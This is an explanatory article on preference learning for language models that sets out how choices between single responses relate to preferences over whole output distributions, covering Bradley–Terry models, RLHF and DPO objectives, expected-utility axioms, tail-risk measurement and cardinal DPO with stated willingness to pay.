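# Comparing output distributions instead of individual outputs in preference learning

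## What does it mean to compare distributions of outputs?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it to make chatbots more helpful and less harmful, after the underlying model has learned to predict text. Each judgement compares individual outputs, as when a person reads two answers to the same question and picks one. But the system that developers release can give many different answers to that question, some often and some very rarely. Comparing output distributions means comparing systems by all the answers they might give and the probability of each. The subject draws on machine learning, statistics and the part of decision theory that deals with choice under risk.

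A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions, a rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*. A language model's policy gives, for each prompt x, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) define a language model this way in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery, so a policy contains one lottery for every prompt.

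### From pairwise judgements to a reward

The current method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to say which showed better behaviour. In some domains people found it easier to compare clips than to give numerical scores, and about an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Later papers applied the method to text. Labelers picked the best of four responses for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and ranked between four and nine for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

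A choice between two responses is not yet a score, and the usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952 for taste tests; one of their examples had two judges compare roast pork from pigs on different diets. As Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recounts, Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula for chess players in 1929. Each item has a positive "worth", and the probability that a person chooses item 1 over item 2 is w₁ / (w₁ + w₂). Taking the logarithm of the worth and calling it the reward, r, gives the form that language-model developers use:

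P(y₁ chosen over y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

The log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the first response's reward minus the second's. A difference of 0 gives the first response a 50% chance of being chosen, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. In one taste test that Bradley analyses, tasters preferred the second version of a product to the first in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. The fitted worths of the two versions, 0.519 and 0.108, imply 83%. The percentages differ slightly because each version has a single worth, fitted to its results against all its rivals.

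For language models, the scores come from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Its developers adjust it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and the comparisons don't determine the zero point. They also don't determine where the uncertainty comes from. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) interpret the probability as the share of a population of annotators who prefer the first response, so 73% can mean that about a quarter of the people disagree. Christiano and colleagues had treated the judgements as those of a single human overseer.

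### Training on the average

Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy against it. The standard objective is

maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over a collection of prompts and over the responses that the policy π generates. The second term compares π with the reference policy π₀, which is the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over responses from π of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is an approximation that is most accurate on responses similar to those it was trained on. A policy that differs enough from π₀ can get high scores for text that no person would like.

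If the policy can represent any distribution, the objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, y) / β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the better response has a probability of 73%. With β = 0.1, its odds rise to about 22,000 to 1. A small β therefore turns a slight difference in reward into near-certainty. Halpern and colleagues, whose β is the inverse of this one, warn that small errors in the reward are amplified in the same way.

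The objective includes the reward only as an average. The penalty depends on the whole distribution of responses, but it measures only how far that distribution has moved, not whether the responses that gained probability were good or bad.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards: if the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward of a response can be read off the policy as β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, write what remains as a constraint on each pair in the data, with y⁺ the response that the annotator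 chose and y⁻ the one that the annotator rejected:

log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] ≥ log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]  for every (x, y⁺, y⁻)

Training enforces this constraint softly, through a logistic loss that shrinks as the left side increases relative to the right. The constraint compares relative changes in probability. If the chosen response goes from a probability of 1% to 2% while the rejected one goes from 10% to 12%, the pair satisfies the constraint, although the policy still produces the rejected response six times as often. The formula does not include the other responses that the policy might give, or how good or bad they are.

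Both methods are still used, but no longer for everything. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps a learned reward model for open-ended quality, which no program can check, and leaves out prompts with complex constraints because the reward model could not assess them reliably. *Thomson* (2026) describes two stages of DPO as a cheaper first step before reinforcement learning. Human preference therefore matters most for the outputs that are hardest to check, such as advice and conversation.

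### From a policy to a distribution of scores

A single reward has to cover both how helpful a response is and how harmful it could be, and these can conflict. If a model is asked how to become a serial killer, for example, it might give a complete answer, which is more helpful, or refuse, which is less harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harmlessness judgements. The cost model's score rises with the harmfulness of the response and is positive for unsafe responses.

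The original goal of Safe RLHF was to maximise average reward while keeping the cost of every response to every prompt at zero or less. Reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee that, so the method limits the average cost instead. Many responses that score as very safe can then offset a few that score as very harmful. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that the average is only one statistic of the cost distribution, and a poor guide when rare outcomes are catastrophic.

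Drawing a prompt x from the prompts that users send, drawing a response y from π(y | x), and computing c(x, y) gives one cost. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of costs, whose shape depends on both the policy and the cost model. A reward model gives a distribution of rewards in the same way. A policy assigns a probability to every possible text, so comparing two policies directly is intractable. Scoring their responses reduces the problem to comparing two distributions over a single number, but this comparison omits anything the score doesn't measure.

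The pooled distribution combines randomness from the choice of prompt with randomness in the response, so it does not show which of them produced a bad score. For example, one medical assistant might give dangerous advice every time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, while another might give it on any prompt, but only once in a hundred attempts. If the advice is equally dangerous, the two assistants have the same distribution of scores over all prompts. But a tester who tries enough different prompts once each will find a prompt that makes the first assistant fail and can reproduce the failure, while the second assistant will seem to fail at random.

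Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that safety tests have mostly varied the prompt and taken only one or a few responses to each. They sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open-weight models and scored them with an automatic judge. They also collected the "greedy" response, which always takes the most likely next token. For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy response was harmful on 1.6% of requests, but at least one of the 10,000 samples was harmful on 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The ranking of the models could also change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until the number of samples per request reached about 1,000, and less safe after that. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because with 10,000 samples per request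 even a rare false alarm by the judge would raise these counts, but one response per prompt is clearly a small sample of a policy's outputs.

### Three policies

The quantile function is a convenient way to describe a distribution of scores. For a fraction p between 0 and 1, the quantile Q(p) is the lowest score such that at least a fraction p of outputs score that much or less. Q(0.5) is the median, and at most one output in a hundred scores above Q(0.99). When higher scores are worse, the quantiles near p = 1 describe the worst outputs.

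Three hypothetical policies answer the same prompt, and the only randomness comes from sampling their responses. Policy A always causes a harm of 1, and policy B always causes a harm of 2. Policy C causes no harm in 99% of its responses and a harm of 100 in the other 1%. These numbers are amounts of harm, such as the money users lose by following the advice. A harm of 100 may or may not be exactly a hundred times as bad as a harm of 1.

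| Fraction p | Harm under A, Q(p) | Harm under B, Q(p) | Harm under C, Q(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| **Mean** | **1** | **2** | **1** |

The mean harm of C is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as that of A. A training objective based only on average harm therefore ranks A and C equally and B last. A has less harm than B in every row, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. C has less harm than A in the first three rows and far more in the last two.

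In preference learning, an annotator compares single responses, such as one from A and one from C, and picks the less harmful. The response from A always has a harm of 1, while the response from C has a harm of 0 with probability 0.99, so C wins 99 comparisons in 100. It wins just as often against B. Each comparison is recorded as a single preference, so when C loses, the record does not show that its response had a harm of 100 rather than 2. The annotator may also never see a harmful response from C, since someone who reads 50 of its responses has about a 60% chance of seeing no harm.

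A and C have the same average harm, but C wins almost every comparison of single responses. Someone most concerned with the worst outcome would notice that only C can cause a harm of 100. These judgments all use the same three distributions and harm scores, so more data about the policies would not settle which one is best. The disagreement is about what Whitfill and Slocum call preferences over models, as distinct from preferences over responses, and even taking an average rests on axioms that a person might reject.

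## What does maximising expected reward assume about preferences between policies?

Ranking policies by average reward reduces each distribution of responses to one number. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences allow this. They identified four axioms for preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Outcomes can be scored so that ranking lotteries by average score reproduces every preference if, and only if, the preferences satisfy all four axioms. A developer who trains on average reward therefore cannot fully represent preferences that violate any of them, however good the data.

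### The four axioms

Let p, q and r be lotteries over responses to one prompt. Write p ≽ q if a person likes p at least as much as q, p ≻ q if they like it more, and p ~ q if they are indifferent. The axioms also use the mixture λp + (1 − λ)r, which draws its response from p with probability λ and from r otherwise. A company creates such a mixture when it sends a random 10% of requests to a new model and the rest to the old one.

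*Completeness* means that for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p. A developer comparing an assistant that gives dying patients a blunt prognosis with one that softens it must therefore prefer one or be indifferent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes indifference from having no preference at all, and the axiom rules out only the latter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many philosophers doubt that rationality requires a view on every pair. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms.

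*Transitivity* means that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. The usual argument for it is the "money pump". Suppose a customer would switch from assistant A to assistant B, and from B to C, but prefers A to C and would pay a fee to switch back. After three switches, the customer has the original assistant and less money. Rankings by win rate can contain such cycles.

*Continuity* means that for any three lotteries with p ≽ q ≽ r, some λ makes q ~ λp + (1 − λ)r. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. Policy p always gives the correct answer, q always refuses, and r always gives a dangerously wrong answer. Continuity implies that a mixture of p and r is exactly as good as always refusing at some probability of the dangerous answer.

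*Independence* means that p ≽ q if and only if λp + (1 − λ)r ≽ λq + (1 − λ)r, for every λ above 0 and every r. Under independence, a developer who prefers new model p to new model q for handling all requests must also prefer p when the new model handles only 10% of them. The old model r handles the other 90% either way, so its quality should make no difference to the choice.

### From the axioms to an average

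Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

p ≽ q  exactly when  Σ p(y) u(y) ≥ Σ q(y) u(y)

where the sums run over all responses y. The proof constructs u. Suppose there are finitely many responses, and that the best is better than the worst. By continuity, each response y has a probability u(y) at which the person is indifferent between getting y for certain and getting the best response with probability u(y) and the worst otherwise. Independence implies that a higher chance of the best response is always better, so only one probability can fit.

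We can replace the responses in any lottery p, one at a time, with these equivalent gambles. By independence, the person is indifferent to each replacement because the rest of the lottery stays the same. Once every response has been replaced, only the best and worst responses remain, and the total probability of the best one is Σ p(y) u(y). If we do the same to q, the two resulting gambles differ only in the chance of the best response. The person prefers the one with the higher chance and, by transitivity, the lottery it came from. Conversely, any ranking by average utility satisfies all four axioms.

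If the correct answer in the medicine example has a utility of 1 and the dangerous answer has a utility of 0, then a refusal has a utility of 0.99 for someone who is indifferent between a guaranteed refusal and a gamble with a 99% chance of the correct answer and a 1% chance of the dangerous one. A policy that answers correctly 60% of the time, refuses 39.5% of the time and gives the dangerous answer 0.5% of the time has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.395 × 0.99 = 0.99105, so this person should slightly prefer it to a policy that always refuses.

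The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant gives another function that represents the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. No other change to the utilities preserves these preferences, because the person's indifference fixes how far each response lies between the worst and the best. Calling one response "twice as good" as another is therefore meaningless, but differences can be compared. The step from the dangerous answer to a refusal is 99 times as large as the step from a refusal to the correct answer. Two people's utilities also have no common unit, so adding them requires a further assumption, which matters for a reward model fitted to the judgements of many annotators.

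Maximising average reward therefore assumes both that the four axioms hold and that the reward is a utility in this sense. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. In the earlier example, policy A always caused a harm of 1, while policy C caused a harm of 100 in 1% of its responses and none otherwise. The two are equally good if utility is minus the harm, but if it is minus the square of the harm, A averages −1 and C averages −100. Someone who prefers A can accept all four axioms and object only to using minus the harm as the utility. It is a separate question whether comparisons of single responses can reveal the right utilities.

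### What follows from linearity

Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities because each response adds its probability times its reward. Since an average can't exceed the largest number in it, a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt is optimal. If several responses tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is equally good. A developer who maximised reward alone would therefore have no reason to want varied responses. In the standard objective, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy provides that reason.

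Linearity also means that a bad response counts in proportion to its frequency. Reducing the probability of a dangerous answer from 1% to zero raises expected utility as much as reducing it from 51% to 50%, if the same response takes its place. In the medicine example, replacing a refusal with the correct answer gains 0.01, and replacing a refusal with the dangerous answer loses 0.99. A developer who maximises expected utility would therefore accept one dangerous answer in place of a refusal if 100 other refusals became correct answers, whether the policy already gives dangerous answers once in a million times or half the time.

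Methods that limit the average cost, such as Safe RLHF, have a goal that does not fit the axioms. Suppose the average cost must not exceed 0, and there are three possible responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 |
| q | 5 | 1 |
| r | 0 | −1 |

Always giving p is allowed but always giving q is not, so p ≻ q. If we mix each half and half with r, the mixture with p has an average helpfulness of 0.5, while the mixture with q has 2.5 and an average cost of exactly 0. Both mixtures are allowed and the one with q is more helpful, so the preference reverses and independence fails. The best policy is to flip a coin between q and r, although q alone is not allowed and r alone is useless. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal, and a second case in which continuity fails.

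### From one prompt to all prompts

A developer chooses one policy for all prompts, and the standard objective averages over prompts as well as responses. Whitfill and Slocum derive this second average by applying the four axioms to whole models. The preferences are the developer's, and mixing two models means mixing their response probabilities separately for each prompt. With finitely many prompts and responses, the preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some function r exists such that a higher value of

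Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y)

always means a better model. The proof uses a framework for choice under uncertainty that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In it, an "act" assigns a lottery over outcomes to each possible state of the world, just as a language model assigns a lottery over responses to each prompt. Economists usually add the assumption that the value of an outcome is the same in every state. Whitfill and Slocum leave it out, because the value of a response clearly depends on the prompt.

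The formula has no separate weight for how often users send a prompt, so r(x, y) must reflect both the prompt's frequency and its importance. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that r is unique up to one scale factor shared by all prompts and a separate additive constant for each prompt. Because every model's probabilities for a prompt add up to one, the constants do not affect the ranking of models. A reward model's zero point can therefore be arbitrary, but the ranking does depend on its scale on one prompt relative to another. In their illustration, model A corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100, while model B improves the answers to two other prompts by 0.2 each. A is better overall, even though B is better on two of the three prompts. If the medical improvement were worth only 0.3, every preference between responses would stay the same, but B would be the better model.

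Summing reward over prompts also rules out some reasonable preferences. Suppose one prompt asks for a joke about a political party, another asks for a joke about its rival, and a model can either joke or decline. One even-handed model jokes about both parties, and another declines both requests. Mixing them equally gives a model with a 50% chance of joking on each prompt. Equally mixing two one-sided models, one that jokes only about the first party and one that jokes only about the second, gives the same model. The two even-handed models must therefore have the same average utility as the two one-sided ones. A developer who prefers both even-handed models to both one-sided ones violates the axioms, and no function r(x, y) can represent this preference for equal treatment.

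### Rewards accumulated over time

An AI agent that edits code or books travel takes many steps before anyone can judge the result. In reinforcement learning, developers usually assign a reward to each step and train the agent to maximise the expected total. Richard Sutton proposed that all goals can be expressed this way, and he called this idea the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues tried to determine exactly which preferences can be expressed this way.

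They apply the four axioms to lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem every history then has a utility, and the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility that it brings. But calculating that reward may require a memory of everything that came before. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t added at the beginning, and let γ be a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t. The axiom is

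[1/(1 + γ)] (t·A) + [γ/(1 + γ)] B  ~  [1/(1 + γ)] (t·B) + [γ/(1 + γ)] A

In terms of utility, this means u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ × [u(A) − u(B)]. Adding a first step t to two futures A and B can shrink the difference between their utilities, but it can't enlarge or reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold if and only if u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h) for every history h, where r(t) is the reward for step t. This is the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. They also formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

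Real tasks can easily break the fifth axiom. For a coding agent, deleting a file is useful tidying if another copy exists, but does serious damage if the agent has just deleted the other copy. The first deletion reverses the preference about the second, so a reward that depends only on the latest action can't represent the goal. Letting the reward depend on more information, such as whether another copy exists, solves this. Bowling and colleagues allow for it by basing the reward on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. A reward model that scores a complete response avoids the problem within that response, but the problem can return over a long conversation.

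### The Allais paradox

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, largely because of two choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, where each gamble otherwise pays nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

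No utility function allows both preferences. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $5 million a utility of 1 and winning $1 million a utility of v. Preferring the certain $1 million requires v > 0.89v + 0.10, or 0.11v > 0.10. The second preference requires the opposite, 0.10 > 0.11v.

The same conflict can arise between policies. Suppose a policy can give an excellent answer (reward 1), an adequate answer (reward v), or a harmful answer (reward 0).

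| Policy | Excellent | Adequate | Harmful | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adequate | 0% | 100% | 0% | v |
| Mostly adequate | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.89v |
| Harmful or adequate | 0% | 11% | 89% | 0.11v |
| Harmful or excellent | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.10 |

A developer might choose the first policy over the second to avoid any harm. The same developer might choose the fourth over the third, since both are terrible and one more percentage point of harm buys some excellent answers. But within each choice, both policies give the same kind of answer in 89% of cases, adequate in the first choice and harmful in the second, and the two choices are otherwise identical. A developer who maximises average reward must therefore choose the first and third policies if v is above about 0.909, and the second and fourth if it is below.

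Some philosophers defend expected utility by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million also brings regret, so it may be worse than just getting nothing. Critics object that if any difference can count as part of the outcome, the axioms may no longer rule out any preferences. This defence also doesn't work for a standard reward model, which gives a harmful answer the same score whether the policy produces it 1% or 90% of the time.

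### Should preferences satisfy independence?

The intuitive case for independence is that only one branch of a mixture happens. Each request goes to either the old model or the new one, and the choice of model for the other branch makes no difference to that request.

A second argument concerns plans made in advance. Suppose a person with Allais's preferences considers two games. Each has an 89% chance of ending immediately, paying $1 million in the first game and nothing in the second. Otherwise, the person chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, they plan to take the certain million in the first game and the gamble in the second. But once they reach the choice, their options are the same in both games, so if they choose by looking only at those options, they will break one of their plans. The economist Peter Hammond turned this into a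 general argument that people who reject expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about more than the consequences of their choices.

This second argument is weaker for a single language model. Its developer sets the response probabilities before release and the sampling software doesn't change them, so the developer gets the policy they planned. The argument is stronger when a company replaces parts of a larger system one at a time, because it then makes the smaller choices separately.

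The case against independence is that a person may reasonably care about the shape of the whole distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin flip between no cups and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by giving the second cup less utility than the first, which is wrong for the person who would enjoy both cups equally.

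Matthew Rabin found a related problem: people who maximise expected utility and are mildly cautious about small gambles must be extremely cautious about large ones. If they would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Rules that drop independence avoid this by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

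These arguments show that a developer who wants any harm to count for more when a policy is otherwise harmless needs an objective other than average reward. They do not settle whether rational people must obey independence.

### Putting safety first

Some people think no amount of helpfulness could justify any added risk of a catastrophe. This view violates continuity but can satisfy the other three axioms. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, preferences can still be represented by expected utility if each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one. The comparison is lexicographic, so the second entry matters only if the first entries are equal.

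Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a simple condition that leads to exactly two utilities. They suppose that one outcome, which they write o†, is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration. For all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and every ε > 0,

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q

They call this axiom Safety First. It conflicts with continuity. Suppose that neither p nor q has any chance of o†, and that p is better than q. Mixing any chance of o† into p makes it worse than q, so no mixture of p and o† is exactly as good as q. If continuity still holds among safe outcomes, each safe outcome o has the pair of utilities (0, u(o)) and the unsafe outcome o† has (−1, 0). The person prefers the policy with the lower probability of o†, and compares the average utility of safe outcomes only if those probabilities are equal.

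This rule has some advantages over a limit on average cost because independence still holds. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under standard conditions, including discounting of later rewards, a single policy that never randomises is optimal from every starting point. With a cost limit, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the earlier coin flip, and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that developers could use lexicographic goals to keep an AI system inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), but acknowledge that goals allowing no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

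Language models normally give every possible text some probability, so two policies will almost never have exactly the same chance of a catastrophic response. The first utility then decides nearly every comparison, however small the difference. If a useful assistant has a 1.1 in a billion chance of a catastrophic response and an assistant that refuses everything has a 1 in a billion chance, the rule favours the second. A developer who finds this unacceptable is willing to accept some added risk of catastrophe for more helpfulness, and has to decide how much.

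## Can judgements of single outputs reveal preferences between policies?

To decide how much risk to accept for more helpfulness, a developer needs to know how much better one response is than another. Developers usually try to learn this from people's choices between single responses, but they may be unable to determine it from such choices, no matter how many they collect.

Suppose a user describes a mole and asks whether it could be cancer. Response a is a correct and detailed assessment, b is advice to see a doctor, and c is false reassurance. Everyone prefers a to b and b to c. One policy always gives b, while another gives a or c with equal chance. Both of these sets of utilities fit the ranking:

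| Utilities of a, b and c | Average for "always b" | Average for "a or c" | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Always b |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | a or c |

With either set of utilities, a person who makes no mistakes chooses a over b, b over c and a over c, and further comparisons only repeat those answers. Any utility for b between 0 and 1 fits these choices, but always giving b is the better policy only if its utility is above 0.5. Statisticians would say that the utility of b is not *identified*, because more data of this kind would not determine it. A ranking does settle some comparisons between policies. For example, replacing some c responses with b responses improves a policy for any utilities that fit the ranking.

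### Where the scale comes from

Annotators sometimes contradict each other and themselves, and the Bradley–Terry model uses how often they do so to place outputs on a scale. Suppose annotators choose a over b 60% of the time and b over c 90% of the time. The log-odds are 0.41 and 2.20, so b lies 84% of the way from c to a, and always giving b is better than flipping a coin between a and c. If the percentages were swapped, b would lie only 16% of the way from c to a, and the coin flip would be better.

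This works only if the frequency of a choice reflects how much is at stake, and Whitfill and Slocum give an example where it doesn't. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. If both shares are 99%, the model assigns both improvements the same value, 4.6. A developer who maximises average reward would then accept one dangerous answer to fix two spelling errors. People agree when a difference is easy to see, whether or not it matters much. If a medical error is so subtle that only 55% of annotators choose the correct answer, correcting it has a value of only 0.2.

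The frequencies are hard to observe. Preference datasets typically contain one comparison for each pair of responses, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, so a reward model has to estimate the frequency from choices between other, similar responses.

The shape of the noise is a further assumption. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*, start from axioms about choice probabilities and prove that they imply

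P(y₁ chosen over y₂ | x) = F(u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂))

for some function u and some increasing function F. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve for F, but other curves also satisfy the axioms, such as the cumulative normal distribution. The difference can matter when choices are lopsided. If annotators choose a over b 60% of the time and b over c 99.9% of the time, the logistic curve gives b a utility of 0.945 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the normal curve gives it 0.924. A developer who compares b with a policy that gives a 93% of the time and c 7% of the time would choose b under the logistic curve and the riskier policy under the normal one.

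Zhou and colleagues also extend choice probabilities to lotteries. In their main version, the annotator sees one response drawn from the lottery, so the probability of choosing the lottery is an average over its responses. If annotators choose a over b 60% of the time and b over c 90% of the time, as above, they would choose a coin flip between a and c over b in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% of cases. That number follows entirely from choices between single responses, so it adds no information about how people feel about gambles. To learn that, a developer has to describe the gamble itself to the annotator.

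### An impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove a general result about trade-offs between prompts. If an algorithm learns only which of two responses to the same prompt was preferred, it cannot be guaranteed to pick the most preferred model. It will fail for some set of models and some preference that satisfies the four axioms of expected utility.

The proof uses the fact that people can agree about every pair of responses and still prefer different models. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. Their preference data are identical, so an algorithm that uses only these data picks the same model for both developers, even though one of them prefers the other model.

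The proof still works if these two developers also agree about every lottery over responses to a single prompt. Asking people about coin flips between a and c would therefore determine the utility of b in the mole example, but would not show how much the mole question matters compared with a poem. Showing that requires comparing an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another.

The theorem concerns the worst case and assumes that choices contain no errors, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that does well for most realistic preferences, or one that infers the scale from noise. Whitfill and Slocum object to using noise, citing the spelling example and their own data. To check whether training involves trade-offs between prompts, they also tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started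 with. Training therefore traded some comparisons off against others, although this doesn't show that the ones that got worse were important.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

To solve this, Whitfill and Slocum ask people how strong their preferences are. Labelers read a prompt and two responses, ranked the responses, and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. One high value, 6.34, was for getting a complete answer about data structures instead of a response containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A low value, 0.13, was for getting the more formal of two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

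The labelers stated payments but didn't actually make them, though Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that stated and real payments are usually similar. In some cases, they asked labelers for values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. The study had only five labelers, a mix of students and freelancers, who agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. The labelers reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing.

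The researchers then changed DPO's loss. Instead of just widening the gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, their version, cardinal DPO, trains this gap to match the stated payment w, by minimising

( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] − w )²

Cardinal DPO predicted the payments on held-out pairs with 55.92% lower squared error than standard DPO. This is good evidence that the payments contain learnable information that the choices alone lack. It is weaker evidence that the resulting model is better, because cardinal DPO is trained to reduce this error and standard DPO isn't.

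Two further experiments used real judgements. In one, a pair of models differed on only three prompts, so a labeler could say directly which model they preferred. Each method then chose a mixture of the two models, and the researchers counted the method as correct if its mixture gave more weight to the model the labeler preferred. In the other, they trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, on the full dataset.

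| Measure | Standard DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the labeler's preferred model (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Ranks held-out pairs correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

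The experiment with three prompts is the most relevant, because it compares the algorithm's choice with a person's preference between whole models. But the two methods disagreed in only 12% of cases, and Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several set-ups and expanded one that looked promising. After full training, cardinal DPO did not rank more pairs correctly, but it did better on the pairs that people valued most and worse on style, which is the trade-off the method aims for. The improvement on Arena-Hard is small in absolute terms, and they report no error bars for the full training runs.

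They also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model served as the true utility. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward than standard DPO, and its average reward after 2,000 training steps was already higher than standard DPO's after 14,000. The labels were the exact differences in reward, without the noise in human estimates, so the result is best seen as an upper limit on what such labels can add.

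### Does willingness to pay measure utility?

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that if the data include willingness to pay for every improvement on every prompt, then fitting a reward to these amounts and maximising its average always selects the most preferred model. The proof assumes that utility is quasi-linear in money: a person's total utility is r(x, y) plus their money, so each extra dollar is worth the same. Someone will then pay exactly r(x, y′) − r(x, y) to replace y with y′, and this amount is a difference in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the kind that predicts choices between lotteries.

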